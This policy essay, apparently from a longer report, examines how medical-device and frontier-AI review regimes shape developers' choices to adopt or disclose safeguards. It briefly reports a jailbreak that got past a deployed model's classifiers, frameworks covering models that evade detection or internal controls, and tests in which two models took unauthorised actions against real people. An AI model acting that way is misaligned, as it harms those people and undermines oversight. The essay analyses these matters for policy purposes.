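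These incentives may be stronger than the ones Boeing and Guidant faced, because both companies had to deal with a regulator whatever they did. For exempt software, a single alarm may have to justify the whole cost of a first filing. FDA policy limits the problem a little, because adding an alarm does not necessarily turn the rest of the product into a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the decision-support guidance, explains that one product can combine exempt functions with device functions, and that the FDA has a separate policy for assessing the device part.

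The FDA has good reason to care about urgency, because people tend to trust a computer's suggestions too readily (automation bias), especially under time pressure. A doctor planning treatment for next year can check the software's reasoning, but a nurse answering an alarm may not have time. The nurse may also stop looking for trouble when no alarm sounds.

American hospitals widely used a sepsis tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records, that did not have FDA clearance. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that the tool had missed about two-thirds of the sepsis patients at their hospital while producing alerts for 18% of all patients. An FDA reviewer would have been right to ask how well it worked. The case also shows that a company may keep an urgent alert in its product without submitting it for FDA review, although the FDA did not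 publish its first final guidance on such software until 2022.

The decision-support exemption encourages at least one useful safety practice, because it gives developers who want to avoid review a reason to make their software easier to question. The FDA recommends that companies meet the exemption's fourth condition by explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, what data they used, and what important information about the patient is missing.

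The FDA's examples show that companies have an incentive to omit urgent features, but not that any company has done so. The 2026 revision allows a better test, because developers can now sell a long-range heart risk score without review but still need permission for a 24-hour one. If review is holding back urgent scores, long-range products should outpace urgent ones by more than differences in demand and difficulty would explain. Hospital software takes time to build and sell, so the result may not be clear for several years.

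### Crisis detection in mental-health chatbots

A company that sells a chatbot for stress or loneliness has to decide how the chatbot should respond when a user mentions suicide. The obvious safeguard is to recognise the danger and direct the user to help. But recognising signs of illness and recommending a response are also much of what makes software a medical device.

The wellness guidance allows a product to say that seeing a professional may be helpful. The message can't name a condition, describe the user's results as abnormal or recommend treatment, and a product that prompts a specific clinical action loses the exemption. The FDA wrote this rule for readings outside a suitable range, such as a high heart rate, and it is hard to apply to a conversation. Telling a user to call a crisis line could count as ordinary good advice or as a clinical prompt. The Congressional Research Service's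 *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the rules had become unclear for both wearables and wellness chatbots, and that the 2026 update partly addressed this by explaining how they apply to wearables.

If the company chooses review, it will probably have to show that its crisis detection works. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), agency officials listed missed or delayed recognition of a crisis among the main dangers of these devices. The committee, a group of outside experts, met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that the committee wanted companies to measure how many harmful events, including suicidal thoughts and self-injury, they failed to detect.

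A chatbot without crisis detection would therefore look deficient in a review, so review encourages the safeguard. The danger is that a company avoids review, in which case the FDA does not ask for the figures. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the same meeting, says that most commercial mental-health apps are wellness products that the agency has not reviewed. By then the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental-health devices, none of which used AI.

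Some developers outside FDA review say they have adopted safeguards. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the committee that the company's chatbot, Ash, already had protections against the main risks, and argued that such products should not face overly prescriptive new rules. Chase Chick, the head of Gray Sky AI, described an app in which a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. Chick also agreed with the FDA that AI tools should not claim to diagnose or treat illness. These statements count against the idea that companies must leave out crisis detection to keep a wellness label. However, both men were promoting their products, and the summary includes no figures on how well the safeguards work.

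None of the 16 public presentations in the FDA's summary described a company leaving out crisis detection to avoid review. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company would be unlikely to tell the FDA that it had weakened a safeguard for that reason. Internal design records would be more useful, as they were in the Boeing case.

Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that relied on scripted replies, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. This is the best-known complaint about review from a chatbot developer, and it concerned the loss of a whole product, including whatever safeguards it had. But Woebot also faced competition from much more capable general chatbots, which had not gone through FDA review.

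Crisis detection is also expensive for reasons unrelated to regulation. Suppose an app has a million users, 1,000 of whom are in danger in a given week (these figures are invented). A detector that catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 900 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If a counsellor has to answer each alert, the company needs enough staff for almost 11,000 conversations a week. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the number of alerts, but it would also miss more people in danger.

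One committee member asked Chick how regulators could stop companies from promising human help and then employing too few people to provide it. Chick replied that the rules must require enough licensed staff for the number of users. A company might therefore leave out human intervention to avoid paying those staff, even if it did not fear the FDA.

State law now gives some companies a separate reason to respond to crises. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and New York has a similar law. Companies are less likely to leave out crisis detection where these laws apply. But they still have an incentive to adopt a capable detector without saying much about it, because a vague description is less likely to sound like medical screening.

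### Frozen models and advance approval of updates

FDA review can also make it harder for a company to update its AI once it is on sale. Developers can often improve a model by training it on new data, but a significant change to an authorised device may require another filing, as it does for ordinary devices. Many developers therefore froze the model before they filed. A frozen model gives the same answer to the same input until the company replaces it, so the tests the FDA examined still apply to the product.

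Freezing becomes a problem when hospitals change. Suppose a model that looks for lung tumours misses 5% of them, but the figure rises to 8% after hospitals buy new scanners. If the model examines 400 patients with tumours each month, it now misses 12 more of them. The company could retrain it in a few weeks, but if preparing and waiting for a new filing takes six months, the model will miss another 72 tumours in the meantime. (All these figures are invented.)

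A predetermined change control plan is meant to prevent that delay. In its original filing, the company describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results an update must achieve. For the tumour model, it might promise to retrain on images from new scanners. It would release an update only if the updated model missed at most 5% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans and produced no more false alarms than before. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without filing again.

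The FDA authorised the first such plans in 2020, before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so. Formal guidance came several years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Early applicants had to infer from individual decisions what the agency would accept, which is the disadvantage of going first that Stern measured in medical devices.

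A plan makes approval of later updates more predictable but adds material to the first review. It also covers only improvements the company can foresee. If researchers discover a new way to make a therapy chatbot encourage self-harm, the best safeguard may be one the plan doesn't include. The number of devices with a plan therefore measures how many companies wanted the option rather than how many useful updates reached patients.

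Many health products that use generative AI will run on someone else's model, and the device maker can't keep that model fixed if the supplier changes it. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how device makers could detect and respond to such changes, perhaps through contracts or technical controls. It also proposed that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential files about their models, which device makers could cite in their own applications.

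Confidential files would help a model developer that is willing to describe its safeguards to the FDA but not to competitors. But confidentiality is a weaker protection than a safe harbour, because the regulator could still act on any problems the file revealed. A developer whose own tests had found a serious weakness would still have a reason not to submit a file voluntarily.

Some critics think constant updates are themselves the danger. Diana Zuckerman, head of the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that it was nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change all the time, especially for an agency short of staff. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine before approval, not afterwards, how a model's performance might drift. A change plan partly addresses these concerns because it sets the tests in advance, but it relies on the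 company to carry them out honestly.

Patients and hospitals have few ways to find out what safeguards a device has. For a device that takes the 510(k) route, the FDA commonly publishes a summary written by the company. The summary mainly has to explain why the device is equivalent to an older one, so it may omit a safeguard that plays no part in that comparison, even if the reviewers knew about it. An exempt app has no such summary. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association urged policymakers to create a public list of authorised mental-health tools so that people could tell them apart from unreviewed ones.

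### Medical software in Europe

European developers have a similar reason to avoid medical claims. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, moved most medical software into a higher risk class. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports a median time of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate for medical devices. As in the United States, whether the rules apply depends largely on the maker's intended use for the product.

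In *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, Svempe (2024) reviewed 34 papers on the regulation and suggested that smaller companies "might opt" to present their products as wellness tools, but did not count any that had done so. The review also found complaints that the rules made it complicated to change software or add features, which could affect safety improvements as well as other updates.

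Digital health and wearables, the fastest-growing product types in Europe, mostly belong to the lower risk classes. Companies may be avoiding the strictest reviews, but apps are also cheaper to develop than implants and easier to sell to millions of people, and the growth figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Regulatory uncertainty might also affect which companies stay in the market. *Stuck in translation* (Landers, Vayena and colleagues, 2023) collected the views of 46 people involved in Swiss digital health, including company staff, investors and regulators. Participants thought that regulatory uncertainty drove out innovators who cared about complying with the rules. If they are right, products could become less safe on average even if no company dropped a safeguard, because the more careful companies would leave. This was the participants' opinion, and the study did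 not track which companies left.

From February 2027, the private organisations that certify medical devices in the EU will have to meet maximum times for each stage of their work and publish how long it takes and what it costs. Researchers could then get better evidence on whether more software companies choose certification when they can predict the wait. The AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices will not take effect at the same time, because the EU has postponed them until August 2028.

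### Low-risk tools and unsupported safety claims

The main argument for the exemptions is that many people would otherwise get no help. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that a chatbot can be therapeutic by listening, summarising and suggesting things to think about, without providing what the FDA considers treatment. Reviewing every such product would use up the agency's time and probably remove many harmless ones from the market. This argument is worth taking seriously because Rogers found no sign that lighter review had made the simple devices moved to Class I more dangerous.

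But a chatbot is less predictable than a hospital bed, and its users may not stay low-risk. In *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, Zuckerman objected that the wellness and medical categories overlap, because ordinary difficulties in coping can unpredictably turn into suicidal thoughts. The company's label describes the intended user, but some actual users will be much sicker.

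Letting wellness companies advertise crisis detection freely would not be enough, because families may watch less closely once they know about the detector. Suppose 100 users of an app reach a crisis in a year, and family or friends would normally notice 50 of them. The company adds a detector that catches 30% and advertises it widely, and families then notice only 20%. If the two kinds of detection are independent, the total detected falls from 50 to 44. With these invented figures, the detector would have to catch 37.5% of crises to keep the total at 50.

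According to the wellness guidance, a product's exemption does not mean that anyone has shown it to be safe or effective. Hull told the committee that Ash users receive repeated warnings that it cannot diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care. These warnings are better than nothing, but Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed them.

Developers can produce evidence that a therapy chatbot works. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College told the committee that early attempts to train a therapy model on support forums and transcripts had produced unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then wrote its own training material with experts, and the resulting chatbot, Therabot, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. This took far more work than relabelling a general chatbot, and a small company may not be able to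 afford it.

Authorisation also would not necessarily leave patients better protected if something went wrong. Abrams warned that companies might use FDA authorisation of an autonomous device as a defence against claims by people it had harmed. Rogers's work on medical devices suggests that such a defence could make companies less attentive to safety, because device companies appear to have paid more attention to it after they lost a similar one.

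The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. A company in the pilot can describe its product as treatment, and learn how often its safeguards fail, before it has to decide whether to file for authorisation. One question in the August discussion paper is whether the FDA could similarly accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

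The same paper does not settle which generative health tools are devices, and it is not even draft guidance. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a badly calibrated system could delay useful tools and discourage investment, which is a common industry prediction. If the FDA moves at the pace it set for earlier kinds of AI, developers may have to wait years for formal guidance, and a wellness label will remain the easier choice for many.

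## Frontier AI: government testing before release in the United States

A company that sells medical software can often avoid FDA review by changing what it claims the product is for. By contrast, government testing of the most capable general AI models before release is officially voluntary. The US government invited developers to submit new models for this testing in June 2026. Ten days later, it used a separate legal power to force two models from the AI company Anthropic off the market.

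### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its testing programme concerns cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".

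A developer may ask whether a model still under development will qualify as a covered model. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30-day limit covers only the period before trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public may then have to wait.

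The order requests access to models but not a description of their safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies taking part may still face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A company could leave a weak safeguard out of its answers, but it would gain less by doing so than in a paper filing, because officials who have the model can test the safeguard themselves.

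The order gives the testers no power to stop a release if they dislike what they find, and it rules out using the programme to create a compulsory licence. But officials have other powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The law firm Ropes & Gray had already warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements.

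### The unpublished framework

The order left most of the details to a framework, which the White House says it finished on 1 August. Officials went through the framework with large AI companies three days later but did not publish it. Public information about it comes mainly from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Officials from various parts of the administration share the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

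Late testing lets officials examine the safeguards that customers will actually get, but it also makes an objection more expensive to address. Owners of nuclear plants made the same complaint when the NRC approved digital systems only after the factory test. The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days. This could reduce the risk from a dangerous model inside the company, which *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a blind spot in many earlier proposals. The limit could also keep the company's engineers from improving a safeguard in the last month before launch, unless officials make an exception.

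A developer can't easily design a model to fall just below a secret threshold, as it could with a published number such as the one in California's SB 53. But the federal test excludes open models, so a more obvious way to avoid it is to publish the model's files. Anyone who downloads them can then remove many of the safeguards. Few leading companies are likely to give away their best model just to avoid the test, since they make their money by charging for access. The exclusion matters more for a company that was already undecided about publishing. Nolan reports that some open developers fear the opposite effect, because customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval.

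Officials have a reasonable case for keeping part of the process secret. As Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. That doesn't explain why the government withholds the whole framework, which the order does not designate as classified. It could publish what it tests for and the standard for passing without releasing the tests themselves. Asked about the withholding, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

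The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have changed the framework since August.

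### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June, a week after the executive order and well before the framework existed. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers.

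Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because a wide margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic adds that it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, although this policy hurt the company with customers. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped look for weaknesses before the launch.

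Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Kessler later declined to confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House, and told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including one living in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'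 nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It also said that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws.

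Anthropic later reported tests supporting this, but it had a strong interest in the result. The government has not published its assessment, so outsiders can't judge how serious the jailbreak was.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, he credited Anthropic with appropriate safeguards but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable returned to general use with a new classifier.

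Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and an older, less capable model answers those instead. The company promised to give the government early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff there would be 20 partners and that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections against sensitive cyber requests and repeated misuse, and had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in them. It also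 said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

The limits ended in early July, about six weeks after the first government previews, when OpenAI was allowed to release the model widely. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted." But just over a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A developer would therefore be wise to assume that its next launch may depend on government permission.

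### What the testing did to safeguards

Review uncertainty was high in both cases. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, but three days after release it lost the right to offer the model freely. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Kessler named CAISI when a member of Congress asked who in the department assesses such risks. If both accounts are right, a company can satisfy the government's technical experts and still have to withdraw its product.

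Yet Fable came back with more safeguards than before. Anthropic built the new classifier after the government had objected to a particular jailbreak, and the two sides worked on the fix together. The company therefore no longer had to guess what officials wanted, the way a developer does when deciding on a safeguard months before launch.

Suppose a stricter filter would cost a company $6 million in lost sales and a forced withdrawal would cost it $90 million (both figures are invented). If the filter cuts the chance of withdrawal from 20% to 10%, it saves $9 million on average, so it is worth adding. But the company may suspect that the decision to force a withdrawal will depend on politics or on how well its executives get on with officials. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the filter would make any difference, the expected saving falls to $4.5 million, and the company leaves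 the filter out. The threat of withdrawal is equally severe in both cases, but it encourages the company to add safeguards only if the company believes they affect the decision.

Developers have some reason for doubt. After the withdrawal, one administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us", and others said the company had failed to "honor" an executive order, though the order did not require anything of the company.

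The order in which the models returned might also affect what companies invest in. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first because officials could approve its users one organisation at a time. They handled GPT-5.6 in a similar way. Approving users individually is a sensible precaution when a safeguard is in dispute, because a model open to the public is exposed to far more attackers. However, it also gives developers reason to think that a list of approved customers will satisfy officials sooner than a better classifier will.

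Neither the companies' statements nor the press accounts of these two launches describe a developer dropping, weakening or withholding a safeguard because it expected testing. This is only weak evidence that developers don't do this, because the programme is a few months old and involves a handful of companies.

Both companies described their safeguards publicly in some detail. This is evidence against the idea that they adopted safeguards without disclosing them, although both were trying to reassure officials and customers at the time, so they had reason to mention their strongest measures.

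Adding safeguards also does not necessarily make a model safer. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the stricter classifier mainly inconvenienced programmers, including some trying to fix security flaws. If the government is right, the inconvenience was justified. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms, so a later version may block fewer requests. An outsider who saw only that change could mistake it for a weakened safeguard.

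The episode could also have the less visible effect of discouraging companies from searching for jailbreaks. A company that searches harder will find more weaknesses, and in June a single reported weakness led to a worldwide shutdown. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that some companies would respond by searching less. Anthropic did the reverse, at least publicly, by opening a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable.

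It also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would make review more predictable if officials also said which scores would lead them to restrict a model. A promise not to punish a company for reporting a low-scoring jailbreak would go further by creating a safe harbour.

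### Access for Britain's AI Security Institute

Developers may also disclose less to testers abroad for reasons unrelated to a weak safeguard or an unpredictable review. A request made in September 2026 called for US agencies to test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. A company that agrees may give the British testers a model later than before, or leave them less time before launch. This change should not count as evidence that safety review discourages disclosure, because the company would be following the US government's wish to test first.

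The loss could still matter, because if the institute receives models only after American agencies have finished, a developer may learn of problems too late to fix them before launch. Besides helping to test Fable before launch, the institute found in July that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests, Nolan reports. The result shows that a second government can find problems a developer needs to know about, though not how the products behave for ordinary customers, since the institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

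### Critics and proposals for a clearer review

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government has created a disguised licensing system. It says no outsider knows what made Fable too dangerous to sell or what made it safe again. Cato also dislikes FDA-style approval, but considers the informal version worse in some ways, because an established agency has to give technical reasons and a company can challenge them. It wants Congress to limit what officials may do.

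Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, warned of delay, uncertainty and cost. The events of June and July partly support those warnings, since all three accompanied even a voluntary programme. The same events are poor evidence for Castro's further claim that review does not improve safety, because Fable's new classifier blocks a technique that worked before. The classifier's value is disputed and depends on how dangerous that technique was.

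Smaller companies that did not attend the August meetings don't know what the framework contains. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A small developer that expects its next model to fall under the framework would have to guess which safeguards officials want, while a large competitor has at least heard the rules described. The disadvantage is probably modest for now, since sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems are likely to fall outside the framework.

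The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for a stronger review. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, since they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

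The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but thinks the burden is manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Independent assessment should reduce errors, and published criteria would make it easier to predict who will get a model early. Even with both, developers would not know how officials will judge a new classifier unless the government also published what evidence about safeguards it expects.

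Some members of Congress want to move the review or make it compulsory. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Another bill, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act contains rules on security testing and transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

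A compulsory review would give officials more power over developers than Executive Order 14409 does. It might still discourage fewer safeguards than the present arrangement if the law set a deadline, stated the standard and allowed appeals. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear and transparent process set by law. Its position is notable because it had just lost two products to a government order, although a large developer can afford a formal review more easily than its smaller rivals can.

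Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but expected further rules on frontier models. Until those rules appear, the Commerce Department can restrict another model by private letter. Kessler said such letters do not necessarily go through the consultation between departments that export licences require. According to Harvard Law Review, it is also unsettled whether answering a foreign user's question counts as an export. A court might eventually decide that it doesn't, but a developer with a model ready to launch is unlikely to wait for the ruling.

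## Frontier AI: laws that require developers to publish their safeguards

In the federal programme, officials test a model themselves, and the developer has to guess what will satisfy them. Developers have much less to guess under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, because the state sets almost no technical standard and each large developer writes and publishes its own safety rules. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own rules, which gives the developer a reason to choose rules it is sure to meet.

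### How a description becomes a legal duty

The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model above the law's computing threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its controls.

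When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow the framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also explain how the company decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new report. This partly resolves the question Guha and colleagues raise about updates, but it leaves the decision to the developer.

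No official approves the framework. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document or fails to report a serious incident. The company is also liable for a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation.

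A company may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late amendments that lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and made assessments of internal use confidential. Another analysis, for the State Assembly, records that the bill's supporters had already dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to satisfy opponents.

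### Why a vague promise is safer than a precise one

Suppose the AI company from earlier examples has tested its monitor and found that it stops 95% of attempts to get help with weapons. The company could promise in its framework to run the monitor on every conversation and keep its success rate above 95%. It could instead promise only "appropriate safeguards", or leave the monitor out of the framework.

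Suppose attackers change their methods and the monitor stops only 90% of attempts for two months. If the company made the precise promise, it has broken its framework. The good-faith exemption may not help, because it covers false statements but not failure to comply with a framework, which is a separate violation. If the company had instead promised appropriate safeguards, it could argue that 90% was appropriate, and if it had never mentioned the monitor, it would not have broken any promise.

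The fine itself is a weak threat. Even for the smallest company the framework duty covers, $1 million is less than 18 hours of revenue. Lawsuits and bad publicity could cost much more. If a shortfall would cost the company $11 million in total and has a 30% chance of happening, the precise promise carries an expected cost of $3.3 million. If that promise would bring in only $2 million from customers who value it, the company will choose the vague one. (All these figures are invented.)

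The monitor is running in all three cases, so the law, like other ratchets, discourages disclosure more directly than adoption. This ratchet is fairly loose because the company can withdraw a promise if it publishes a reason. A company that expects to replace its monitor within a year may still prefer not to have to publish a reason each time.

### New York, Illinois and the European code

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The RAISE Act also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. These differences make reporting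 more urgent and violations more expensive, but they do little to change a developer's choice between precise and vague safety commitments.

The European Union handles disclosure differently, through duties that its AI Act imposes on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives these developers a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must satisfy the law in some other way.

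| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Report on each new model | Published summary | Detailed report to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Part of the developer's confidential documents |
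| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

A developer can therefore describe a new monitor to European officials in detail without showing the description to competitors, attackers or journalists. The code also makes it harder to rely on a vague or outdated framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the code as requiring signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, defined as one that "goes beyond best practice". A company that leaves out a useful safeguard its rivals are using could fall short of that standard. In the earlier payoff model, the code lowers the payoff for a product that shows no safeguard.

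The code also allows for new kinds of safeguard. Its introduction says that if a developer can show equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, officials should recognise this as an advance. That should reassure a company whose monitor works differently from others, but it must still produce the evidence, and nobody has settled what evidence is enough.

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and its head of global affairs complained that the code created legal uncertainties for developers. This is a clear example of a company citing uncertainty about review as a reason not to join a disclosure scheme. However, it is weak evidence that the uncertainty was decisive, because Meta also objected that the code went beyond the law. Meta did not name any safeguard that it would give up.

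### Separate documents for the law and for company policy

If legal risk makes developers cautious, their legally binding documents should be vaguer than their voluntary ones. Competition and trade secrets would explain this difference less well, because rivals can read both. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written one document of each kind, which allows a rough comparison.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major technology company to release such a plan. The framework covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said this would be its framework for SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it believed best practice should be.

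OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework, which predates the law, remained "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. A new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU code.

The new document describes dangers in more detail than safeguards. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For instance, a model reaches the middle tier for loss of control if it can reliably evade several methods of detection. But the section on mitigations does not tie any particular safeguard to a tier. OpenAI writes there that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and tailors them to the model. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk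 is too high, though OpenAI itself decides what is too high.

OpenAI is more specific about how it protects the files that contain its models, listing encryption, multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person. The company knows it can maintain these ordinary security measures. Safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour are newer and less reliable, so a binding promise about them is riskier.

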